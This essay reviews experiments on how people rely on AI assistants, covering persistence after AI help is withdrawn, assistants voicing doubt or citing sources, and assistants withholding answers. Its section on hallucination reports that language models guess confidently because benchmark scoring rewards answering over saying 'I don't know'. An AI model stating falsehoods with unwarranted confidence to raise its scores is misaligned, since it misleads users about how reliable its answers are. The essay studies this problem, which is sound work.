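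Confidence ratings still helped somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. After adjusting for whether the advice was right and whether people had payment and feedback, each ten-point increase in confidence was associated with 22% higher odds of being correct. If answers rated at 60 were right half the time, answers rated at 90 would be right about 64% of the time. If people could have skipped puzzles, they would probably have avoided some errors, but they would have had little warning of the errors that came from the chatbot.

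Adding a "skip" button to Study 3 would not have been enough to show whether right advice reduces "I don't know" responses as much as wrong advice does, because wrong answers carried no penalty and participants always had a reason to guess. An experiment could test this by making the assistant right or wrong at random, penalizing errors, and letting participants decline to answer.

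## Skipping problems during AI help and after it is withdrawn

A person can decline to answer because she doesn't know, or because working out the answer is too much trouble. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Grace Liu et al.) mostly concerns the second reason. In its experiments, 1,222 people worked on fraction problems or reading questions with a "skip" button. Some also had a chatbot that already held the right answers, and they skipped less than people working alone. After the chatbot was taken away, they skipped more than the others, by three to nine percentage points depending on the experiment.

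### Three experiments with a skip button

In Experiment 1, 354 people on Prolific worked through 15 fraction problems for a flat $2.60. The easiest, such as 5/6 − 1/3, took one step, and the hardest took three. For the first 12 problems, one group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared, and everyone did the same last three problems alone. The researchers had told the AI group in the instructions that the chatbot would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones.

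Experiment 2 repeated this with 667 people. In Experiment 3, 201 people read pairs of short texts that disagreed and chose which of four responses one writer would give the other. They answered five questions with or without the chatbot and then three without it.

People with access to the chatbot solved nearly every fraction problem while it was available, according to The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine*. Skipping fewer problems did them no harm because the chatbot was right, unlike the film assistant.

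The table shows results for the last three problems, when nobody had help. The percentages answered wrongly and the accuracy among answers given can be calculated from the other columns.

| Experiment | Solved (%): control / AI group | Skipped (%): control / AI group | Wrong (%): control / AI group | Accuracy among answers given (%): control / AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 74 / 57 | 11 / 20 | 15 / 23 | 83 / 71 |
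| 2, fractions | 77 / 71 | 7 / 10 | 16 / 19 | 83 / 79 |
| 3, reading | 89 / 76 | 1 / 8 | 10 / 16 | 90 / 83 |

The AI group solved fewer problems in every experiment, and none of these gaps is likely to be due to chance. The evidence that the AI group skipped more problems is weaker. The difference was statistically clear in Experiment 1 (p = .020) and Experiment 3 (p = .008) but not in Experiment 2 (p = .24), the largest. On average, extra skipping accounts for about half of the AI group's shortfall in correct answers in each experiment, and extra wrong answers account for the rest.

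In Experiment 3, the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts that fast. This makes sense as a measure of effort, but someone who clicks on an option after three seconds has guessed rather than declined to answer. Skips were also rare, with about 20 in total among the 85 people in the AI group and two or three among the 83 in the control group. When the researchers left out the two lowest scorers in the AI group, its skip rate fell from 8% to 6%, though the difference from the control group remained statistically clear.

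### The people missing from Experiment 1

Experiment 1 had the largest gaps, but they are the least trustworthy. To make sure everyone could do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People in the AI group could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. This rule and a simple attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group (26%) but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3%).

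The exclusion rule removed weak participants from the group working alone but left them in the chatbot group, and it probably did the same with unmotivated ones. Someone working alone who skipped 10 of the first 12 problems could have solved at most two, so the rule excluded them. An equally unmotivated person with the chatbot could ask it for all 12 answers and stay in the sample.

This difference in dropout could explain nearly the whole result. If the AI group had lost members at the control group's rate, about 44 more people would have dropped out. Those 44 could plausibly have skipped half of the last three problems and solved one in ten, if they could barely do fractions or didn't want to do them. The remaining 141 would then have skipped 11% and solved 72%, almost the same as the control group.

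Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and address it in Experiment 2. Everyone first tried three easy fraction problems without help, and the researchers dropped those who solved none. This time they lost 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The control group also got a sidebar with worked solutions to the three easy problems, and it disappeared when the AI group lost the chatbot. With these changes, the gap in solving shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipping shrank from 9 to 3. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, the AI group still solved fewer of the final ones (78% against 85%), but the skip rates were 7% for the AI group and 5% for the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

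Experiments 2 and 3 are therefore the better evidence. Combining them, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a small but probably nonzero standardized difference in skipping of about 0.17.

Unequal dropout may still have affected these results. The AI group was larger in all three experiments, with 644 people in total against 578. Random assignment would produce a split at least this uneven only about 6% of the time. If these totals exclude people who quit partway through, more people may have quit while working alone than while using AI. Those people would have been the least persistent participants, so their absence would make the control group look more persistent than it was.

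### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of Experiment 2, people in the AI group reported how they had used the chatbot. Most (61%) had mainly asked it for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% said they hadn't used it.

| Group in Experiment 2 | People | Solved without help (%) | Skipped without help (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for answers | 189 | 65 | 13 |
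| Asked for hints | 82 | 76 | 5 |
| Did not use the chatbot | 37 | 89 | 7 |
| Control group | 277 | 77 | 7 |

Because participants chose how to use the chatbot, the results don't show that asking for answers makes people give up while asking for hints doesn't. Someone who wants to finish quickly will ask for answers while she can and press "skip" when she can't, even if the chatbot hasn't changed her. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a review of the evidence, Fan (2026) similarly objects that stronger or more motivated people may be the ones who seek explanations.

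Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not necessarily causal, though they note that the groups had similar solve and skip rates on the three easy problems at the start. That is somewhat reassuring, but three easy fraction problems are a poor test of who will still be trying after a dozen harder ones. People who ignored the chatbot solved 89% of the final problems, against 77% in the control group, although neither group had used any AI. Unless that gap is due to chance, the people who ignored the chatbot were already better at fractions or more determined.

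Stronger evidence would come from changing how people use a chatbot and seeing whether their later work improves. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) did this with fraction problems in *Designing Against Deskilling*. After each practice problem, some participants got a short note on how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their own practice. The notes reduced requests for complete answers from about 17% of problems to 12%, and raised scores on a later test without AI from 60% by five or six percentage points. Both effects were only narrowly significant on one-sided tests. A points system that rewarded people for asking for less help had no clear effect on either outcome.

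### Why a skip is not an "I don't know"

The first of the final problems in Experiment 2 was (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. Anyone who remembers the rules can solve it on paper in about a minute, by adding the fractions to get 11/12 and then multiplying by 3/5 to get 11/20. People who skip a problem like this may simply not want to do the work. People who decline a film question, such as which pet Asenath had, mostly lack the knowledge, and they can't work out the answer if they haven't seen the film.

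The payoffs differed too. In the film experiments with money at stake, declining protected people from a loss. In the fraction experiments, pay was the same for right answers, wrong answers and skips. With no gain and no loss, the formula for the confidence threshold reduces to zero divided by zero and gives no advice. What remains is effort. If a right answer is worth v to a person, perhaps from pride or a wish to be helpful, and she has a chance p of reaching it with effort e, she should try when

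pv > e.

Pressing "skip" saves e. It offers no protection from error, since errors were free.

Liu and colleagues go further and call skipping a measure of motivation and persistence "independent of ability". That is too strong, because p is in the formula and e depends on skill. Someone who has forgotten how to divide fractions will expect to fail and find the attempt tiring. The control group had just practiced for about ten minutes, while many people in the AI group had been copying answers. The problem above had also appeared earlier in the experiment, so most people working alone had already tried it. Some of the extra skipping may therefore reflect missed practice rather than lower motivation.

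In all three experiments, the AI group skipped more problems and was less accurate on the ones it answered. The extra skipping therefore doesn't look like extra caution, since people who become choosier about which questions to answer should get a larger share of those answers right. Weaker skills could hide a small increase in caution, but nothing in the figures suggests one.

Ackerman's experiments on opting out suggest that the word on the button matters little, so the difference lies in the task and the payoffs. To separate lack of effort from lack of knowledge, a researcher would do better to record how long people worked before skipping and to pay some of them for right answers. If payment made the skips disappear, lack of effort was the main reason for them.

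### Two proposed mechanisms

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner after using AI. One is that the chatbot changes how long people think a problem should take. After a dozen answers that arrived in seconds, a minute with pen and paper feels slow. Each use of the chatbot would then make unaided work feel harder and the next use more attractive. The other reason is that people who don't struggle with problems never find out what they can do, so they may give up on problems they could have solved.

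The experiments were not designed to test either idea, but other research gives a few hints. If AI makes unaided work feel harder, people should report more effort afterwards. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, people rated the mental effort of the later test at 7.8 out of 9 if they had practiced with the assistant and 7.6 if they had practiced without it, which is hardly a difference. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how accurately they predicted their scores, or in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. These results are only weak evidence against the proposed mechanisms, because most people in that experiment never asked for a complete answer.

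*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that, after a round of a board game without AI help, people who had earlier played with it rated their success higher than people who had never had it, although they played no better on average. If they misjudged their play, they overrated it, which would be unlikely to make them give up.

A simpler possible explanation is annoyance. Participants who lose an effortless source of answers near the end of a dull task may feel that the remaining work isn't worth it. The disappearing sidebar in Experiment 2 doesn't rule this out, since the control group lost only three solutions it had already seen. Taking away a calculator would be a better comparison. If people skipped just as much after losing a calculator, the effect would have little to do with AI in particular.

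### Later experiments and longer periods

Maier and colleagues come closest to a replication. They used the same fraction task, and of their 704 British participants, 137 practiced with an ordinary assistant and 146 practiced alone. On the later test, those who had practiced with the assistant solved 62% of the problems, and those who had practiced alone solved 65%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss as large as the one in Experiment 2. Their main outcomes did not include skipping, so the finding on persistence still lacks a direct replication.

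Participants also had more reason to practice, because they knew from the start that they would face a test without AI. The assistant offered guidance unless someone explicitly asked for the answer, and fewer than 40% ever did. Maier and colleagues think that having to ask for the answer may explain why they found no clear harm.

Research on other tasks is mixed. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that students in a course on mathematical proofs earned higher homework scores with AI but did about equally well on an exam without it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that some of the benefit remained after the assistant was removed, although its follow-up questions were about the task people had just done. Fan cites an experiment with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores, and most of the gain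 remained a week later. Fan also cites an experiment with 120 people in which those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test after 45 days.

Liu and colleagues warn that the effects of daily use over months or years could be "profound and difficult to reverse". Their evidence covers three fraction problems given immediately after a session of 10 to 15 minutes, and any loss of persistence may have disappeared by the next day. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* covers nearly three years of data from a mathematics learning platform after ChatGPT's release, but it measures study time and retention, and it did not randomly assign anyone to use AI.

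Paying for right answers may also change what people do after help ends. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, paid 124 people for each logic puzzle they solved. In the middle phase, some could buy hints from a simulated AI, each revealing the position of one object. Once the hints were gone, all the groups placed objects equally accurately, but the group that had had cheap hints took 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 for the group that had never had any. They may have been slower because they had practiced less, but with 18 cents at stake on each puzzle, they put in the extra time.

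## Medical and factual questions when the assistant voices doubt or gives reasons

The assistant in the film experiments never sounded unsure. If its tone made people less likely to say "I don't know", they might say it more often when an assistant admits doubt. An assistant can also give reasons, sources or a warning. Researchers have tested all of these, but mostly in experiments where participants had to choose an answer, so the effect on declining is untested. The experiments do show how much less often people follow wrong advice, and how much less often they follow right advice as a result.

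### "I'm not sure, but..."

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people could not answer from memory. The assistant was a fictional search engine called "AI System A". Its replies came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong.

One group saw the replies in confident form, beginning with "Yes" or "No". For a second group, half of the replies began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For a third group, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group had no assistant. Everyone could search the web and had to choose yes or no.

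| Percentage of questions | Confident replies | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the assistant | 80.9 | 74.8 | 77.6 | 58.4 |
| Correct | 63.9 | 72.8 | 67.9 | 74.2 |
| Correct when the assistant was right | 88.5 | 90.2 | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| Correct when the assistant was wrong | 33.0 | 47.8 | 40.1 | 64.7 |

(These are estimates from separate statistical models, so the last two rows do not average exactly to the second.)

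First-person doubt lowered people's agreement with the assistant by six percentage points and raised their accuracy by nine, and neither change is likely to be due to chance. Impersonal doubt had effects about half as large, which could be due to chance. When the assistant was wrong, people who saw confident replies gave the wrong answer 67% of the time, compared with 35% for people without an assistant. First-person doubt reduced this to 52%, removing a little under half of the errors the assistant had added. People without an assistant were still the most accurate group, probably because nearly all of them searched the web.

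Participants' comments suggest why the wording mattered. Those who read "I'm not sure" more often attributed the doubt to the system's own limits (21% versus 7%), while those who read "It's not clear" more often attributed it to hard questions or conflicting information. First-person doubt also made people less keen to use the system again, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid that wording.

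The participants were probably more careful than the general public, because Kim and colleagues discarded 252 of the 656 responses under preset rules for removing bots and inattentive people.

The researchers also placed the doubt at random, so it was as common on right replies as on wrong ones. When replies with and without doubt are compared within each group, the impersonal wording had the larger effect, although it had the smaller one between groups. Impersonal doubt reduced agreement with right replies from 95% to 83%, and with wrong ones from 67% to 52%. First-person doubt reduced agreement with right replies only from about 93% to 89%, and with wrong ones from 56% to 48%.

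The two comparisons are consistent if first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure", on one question makes people warier of the assistant's answers to others. People who saw first-person doubt in some replies agreed with 56% of the wrong replies that expressed no doubt, while people who never saw any doubt agreed with 67% of wrong replies. These estimates are exploratory and rough, but they suggest that people treated the doubt partly as information about the assistant in general.

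### General and selective distrust

General distrust makes people follow less advice, whether right or wrong, while selective distrust makes them follow less wrong advice but still follow most of the right advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally makes a similar distinction between the loss from following an AI too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell its good advice from its bad.

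In a hypothetical example, an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Its user, who knows nothing about the subject, copies every confident answer and says "I don't know" whenever the assistant voices doubt.

| | No doubt | Doubt on 30 answers at random | Doubt on 30 answers, mostly wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers doubted | 0 | 18 | 5 |
| Wrong answers doubted | 0 | 12 | 25 |
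| Right answers given | 60 | 42 | 55 |
| Wrong answers given | 40 | 28 | 15 |
| Accuracy among answers given | 60% | 60% | 79% |
| Score at +1 for right, −1 for wrong | 20 | 14 | 40 |

Random doubt cuts her errors from 40 to 28, but she also gives up 18 right answers, so her score falls. A report on overreliance could still present the drop in errors as a success. When the doubt tracks errors, she loses only five right answers and her score doubles. If a wrong answer lost ten points instead of one, even random doubt would improve her score, from −340 to −238, but she would score higher, at zero, by declining every question.

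General distrust therefore helps when the assistant is too unreliable to follow. The medical experiment came close to that, since its assistant was right on half of the yes-or-no questions, no better than a coin flip. In the reply-by-reply figures, impersonal doubt raised accuracy by about 15 points when the assistant was wrong and lowered it by about 12 when the assistant was right. Adding such doubt at random would raise accuracy only if the assistant were right less than about 57% of the time. For first-person doubt, the threshold is roughly 70%. GPT-5.5 got five of the six film questions right, and with an assistant that accurate, random doubt would probably do more harm than good.

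Real chatbots' expressions of doubt have been a poor guide to when they are wrong. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models seldom hedged, and a 2023 experiment in which their stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. Newer models may do better, but a user can't tell from the wording alone whether an answer that includes "I'm not sure" is more likely to be wrong.

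Steyvers and colleagues estimated how people would judge a model's answers if its wording matched its internal probability of being right. They showed people explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Then they kept only the ratings for explanations whose wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In this subset, people's confidence was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than it was with the models' ordinary explanations.

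Yet people's answers to the multiple-choice questions became no more accurate. They could tell when the model was probably wrong, but they didn't know the right answer. Across these experiments they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answers to the same questions. "I don't know" would be most useful to people who doubt the advice but have no better answer, and the experiments didn't offer that option. If they had, the assistant's matched expressions of doubt might have prevented many errors without increasing the number of right answers.

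### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Reasons might help people judge an answer for themselves. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people, who each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers. A fictional assistant called "Theta" answered half of the questions incorrectly. Its replies included a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but not run their own searches, and they could not decline to answer. They could also write a follow-up question they would have liked to ask Theta.

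| Reply contained | Followed right answers (%) | Followed wrong answers (%) | Had a follow-up question after right / wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 | 71 / 65 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 28 / 28 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 34 / 47 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 | 13 / 26 |

Explanations increased how often people followed right answers by 11 points and wrong answers by 5, but Kim and colleagues report no statistically clear difference between the two increases. Sources without explanations raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, which is the pattern of selective distrust.

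When Theta gave only an answer, people followed it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers had kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test got right, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible, as it did on Koriat and Goldsmith's deceptive questions. Adding sources was enough to make people follow Theta slightly more often when it was right. People opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where Theta gave any, so some of the benefit may have come from seeing the pages' titles and addresses.

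Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which would make Brazil's share about half. People followed 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions were accidental and affected only three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the gap. If the contradictions helped people reject wrong answers, they helped only a little, since people still followed most of the answers that had them.

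In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Even short explanations, typically 24 to 34 words, made people more confident than a bare statement of the answer and the model's certainty. A few words of justification seem to be enough to make an answer look better supported, and readers without expert knowledge can't easily check whether it is.

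Presenting arguments on both sides is one possible remedy. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had people judge an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong, and people earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Those who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right answers and about 53% of the wrong ones (calculated from the published figures). Those who also saw an explanation in favor of the answer accepted 75% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones. Those who saw arguments for and against it accepted 68% and 47%, which is more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people accepted when they saw only the answer.

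People who read the model's full reasoning, the long working it produces before answering, made correct judgments as often as people who read two-sided arguments (60.4% in both groups, against 53.8% with the answer alone). Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones is therefore too strong. With only 25 people per group, even the improvement over the answer alone could be due to chance.

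Before seeing each AI answer, participants could say that they were unable to solve the problem. After seeing it, they had to call the answer correct or incorrect, so they could no longer say they didn't know.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and missing conclusions

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of making people more careful with advice from GPT-4o. The 400 participants each answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They had to answer each question twice, first alone and then after seeing advice of random quality, and earned a small bonus for correct answers at each stage.

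One group saw the advice unchanged. A second saw it with a reminder to verify the information, and a third saw it with colored highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. A fourth group got the reasoning without the conclusion and had to work out which answer it supported. The table covers logic questions on which people's first answer differed from the advice.

| Advice on logic questions | Followed when right (%) | Followed when wrong (%) | Difference (points) |
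|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66 | 56 | 10 |
| With a disclaimer | 71 | 44 | 27 |
| With highlighting | 52 | 38 | 14 |
| Without the conclusion | 58 | 37 | 21 |

All three changes reduced overreliance, though the result for the disclaimer was borderline. With highlighting, people followed wrong advice less often by 18 points and right advice less often by 14. This looks mostly like general distrust, but the drop for right advice could be chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved Bo and colleagues' measure of appropriate reliance, which is the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice.

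The disclaimer's success is surprising because it was identical on every reply, so it couldn't show which replies were wrong. It may have made people reread the question, which helps with a logic puzzle that contains everything needed to solve it. The result may also have been luck, since the researchers compared this ratio with the unchanged advice twelve times, counting three definitions of reliance for the jars, and only the disclaimer's result on the logic questions was significant (p = .04).

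On the jars, no change improved the ratio. Leaving out the conclusion meant people had to do the last step of the arithmetic to find the suggested number. The share who moved toward good advice at all fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved toward bad advice fell from 85% to 57%. People seem to have skipped the arithmetic whether the advice was good or bad.

None of the changes significantly affected final accuracy. Across all groups, people got 36% of the logic questions right alone and 46% with advice. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice, they would have reached 62%. Their confidence did little to help them choose, because it rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones.

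In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight medical questions of the kind used in the 2024 experiment. Highlighting uncertain words in red made people agree with the AI more often. A single uncertainty score for the whole reply did not increase agreement, and it lowered people's confidence in their own answers. Neither reliably improved accuracy. People may have agreed more with highlighted replies because they assumed that somebody had checked the words that weren't red.

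General warnings have a poor record too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the evidence and cites an experiment in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Another intervention made people more skeptical of AI in general but no less influenced by particular false claims. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better in three fields. The distinction between general and selective distrust would predict this, since such descriptions give people some idea of which answers to doubt.

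### Whether doubt would bring back "I don't know"

The confidence ratings give some idea of what people would have done if they could have declined to answer. In the medical experiment, first-person doubt in a reply lowered people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.42 to 4.26 on a five-point scale, and impersonal doubt lowered it from 4.36 to 4.18. These drops are statistically clear but small, and people this confident would rarely decline to answer. Some had checked elsewhere and were confident in what they found.

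Sources might even make people less likely to decline to answer. In the 2025 experiment, adding links to a bare wrong answer made people less likely to follow it, but raised their average confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Follow-up questions are a more direct sign of hesitation. About two thirds of people had one after a bare answer. An explanation reduced this to 28%, whether the answer was right or wrong. With sources alone, more people had questions after wrong answers (47%) than after right ones (34%), so at least some of their hesitation was warranted.

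An assistant's tone may also affect how sure people are of themselves. Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed, even after the AI was no longer involved. If doubt carries over in the same way, an unsure assistant would make people more willing to say "I don't know", including on questions they could have answered.

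The closest evidence on that choice comes from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024). Participants could use a model's answer to a trivia question or, according to Blanchard and colleagues, look the answer up themselves. They relied on the model 88% of the time when its answer began "I'm sure it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, but a fall from 88% to 4% is far too large to be chance.

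In the medical experiment, by contrast, people still gave the assistant's answer to more than 70% of the questions on which it voiced doubt. It worded its doubt more mildly, and with only two possible answers, people would often have agreed with it anyway. But they also had to answer yes or no, whereas the trivia participants could put off answering by searching. Saying "I don't know" also puts off answering, but it is less attractive than a search because it doesn't lead to an answer.

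## Financial decisions with an assistant that sometimes withholds advice

An unsure assistant can voice doubt and answer anyway, or it can give no answer, which is called AI abstention. In the film experiments, the assistant's ready-made answer seems to have displaced "I don't know", so people might say "I don't know" more often if their assistants sometimes abstained. Many language models seldom abstain, partly because of how developers test them. The main experiment on AI abstention covered here measured whether people accept an assistant's advice after seeing it withhold advice, not whether they become more willing to say "I don't know".

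### Why language models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain in two steps why models state falsehoods with confidence. The first step concerns a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has hardly seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Marcoccia and colleagues reasoned similarly when they chose film details that few people write about.

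Developers could train a model to say "I don't know" about facts it hasn't learned, such as a person's birthday, but most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model therefore scores better on average by guessing the birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, than by saying "I don't know". Because a wrong answer loses no points, the payoff threshold is zero and every guess is worth making.

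Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests of language models they examined give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, another language model rates replies from 1 to 10, and may still score "I don't know" lower than a passable reply containing invented facts.

They propose announcing a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With that penalty, answering pays only when a model's chance of being right is above t. A threshold of .5 means a penalty of one point, and .9 means nine. (For .75 the paper prints a penalty of two points, but the formula gives three.)

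OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table can be calculated from the others.

| Percentage of questions | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer given | 52 | 1 |
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Accuracy among answers given | 46 | 24 |
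| Score at +1 for right, −1 for wrong | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini wins by two points on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. It answers 51 more questions per hundred, which gives it two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones.

The same table also complicates the argument. GPT-5-thinking-mini was judged on the same leaderboards and still declined to answer half the questions, so a developer can evidently train a model to hold back despite them. Kalai and colleagues show that the usual scoring rewards guessing, but they don't measure how much of the guessing in actual models comes from it. Models may also guess because customers dislike assistants that voice doubt.

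### How often current models withhold an answer

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that does penalize wrong guesses, using hard factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so withholding an answer doesn't lower it. When Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, launched it in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero.

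Scores have risen a lot since then, but models from the same developer have not steadily become more cautious. Artificial Analysis (2026) published figures in September for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Fable 5.2 now leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a newer version from which the company removed questions that had become too easy. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the published figures.

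| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Withheld or only partly answered (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (newer questions) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 |

Fable 5.1 gave about two more right answers and two more wrong ones per hundred questions than Fable 5, so its net score didn't change. Other Anthropic models changed in the same way in 2026. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 withholds answers less often than Mythos 5, and so gives more right and more wrong answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 also answers more often when it is uncertain. It now gives wrong answers to 50% of the questions it doesn't get right, 14 percentage points more than before. Fable 5.2 does so for about 57% (12 out of 21).

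Google's Gemini 4 models behave very differently. When Gemini 4 Argon doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer only 4% of the time, and withholds or only partly answers the other 96%. Its net score is no higher than the 64 points in third place, so it got at most about two thirds of the questions right and withheld or only partly answered roughly a third or more.

Which of the two assistants is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. At equal stakes, Fable 5.2 has the higher score. With the nine-point penalty for a 90% threshold, it would score −29 points per hundred questions, and Gemini 4 Argon would beat that even if it got only one question in ten right. Fable 5.2 might withhold more answers if its instructions included such a penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold.

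So not all leading assistants still guess when they don't know. A person who switches assistants may go from one that nearly always answers to one that often doesn't, so it is worth knowing how people respond.

### Eight decisions about money

For *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) recruited 600 people in the United States through Prolific. After excluding bots, inattentive people and anyone who misunderstood the instructions, they had 455 participants. To get enough people who felt sure or unsure about money, they recruited 100 who had trading accounts and helped run their household's finances, and another 100 who were barely involved in their household's finances.

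Each participant made eight decisions about matters such as credit cards, debts and retirement savings. In one scenario, a 30-year-old has $20,000 in a retirement account and won't touch it for 30 years. Two of the five options are good: a mixture of stock and bond funds, and a fund that adjusts its investments as retirement approaches. The other three are poor, including putting everything into one technology company.

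Participants first chose an option and rated their confidence in it. Then they saw a message from the assistant and could keep their choice or change it. They never learned whether they had chosen well. The researchers had prepared the advice with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked it, so the assistant recommended only good options.

The two groups differed in only part of the experiment:

- On tasks 1 and 2, the assistant approved a good choice and corrected a poor one, for everybody.
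- On two of tasks 3 to 6, picked at random, one group saw only "No advice available". On two of the same four tasks, also picked at random, the other group got advice to choose a good option other than their own.
- On tasks 7 and 8, the assistant again recommended a good option that the person had not chosen, for everybody.

The measure was how often people switched to the recommended option on tasks 7 and 8. Switching often gained them nothing, because on 62% of these decisions their first choice was already good and the assistant recommended the other good option. In one scenario, the two good options are savings at 5% interest compounded once a year and at 4.94% compounded twice a year, which differ by ten cents a year on $10,000. Ignoring advice to swap one for the other loses very little, so a low rate of acceptance here doesn't by itself mean underreliance.

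### Acceptance of later advice

Before the tasks, participants rated statements such as "I am able to recognize a good financial investment" on a five-point scale. The researchers called the 115 people who scored in the top 30% experts, though the label reflects only how those people saw themselves.

| Later advice accepted (%) | Advice on every task | Advice sometimes withheld | Difference (points) |
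|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2 | 53.3 | +15.1 |
| Everyone else | 73.4 | 68.1 | −5.3 |

When the assistant withheld advice, experts' acceptance rose by 15.1 points and other people's fell by 5.3, a gap of 20.4 points. The preregistered prediction was about this gap, which statisticians call an interaction. If withholding had the same effect on both groups, a gap this large would be unusual (p = .027, or .016 after adjusting for first-choice confidence, response times and other differences). The result also holds, though only just, when the analysis uses people's exact self-ratings instead of two groups (p = .049 without the adjustments).

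An interaction test can show that two effects differ even if neither is well established on its own. The fall among non-experts could easily be chance (p ≈ .20 from the published estimates), so Wolczynski and colleagues write that withholding "tends to" reduce acceptance in this group. They state the rise among experts as a plain fact, but it is not much firmer (p ≈ .07 from the published standard errors). The adjusted estimate is larger, but the whole rise is about 18 of the 120 decisions that experts in the withholding group made on the last two tasks.

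The result also depends on how strictly one defines an expert. With a lower cutoff that counts nearly half the sample as experts, the gap between experts and others is small and could be due to chance. The gap grows as the cutoff rises, and is largest when only the 30 or so people with the highest self-ratings count as experts. Wolczynski and colleagues think the effect appears only in people who firmly consider themselves experts. That is reasonable, but the expert groups at the highest cutoffs are very small.

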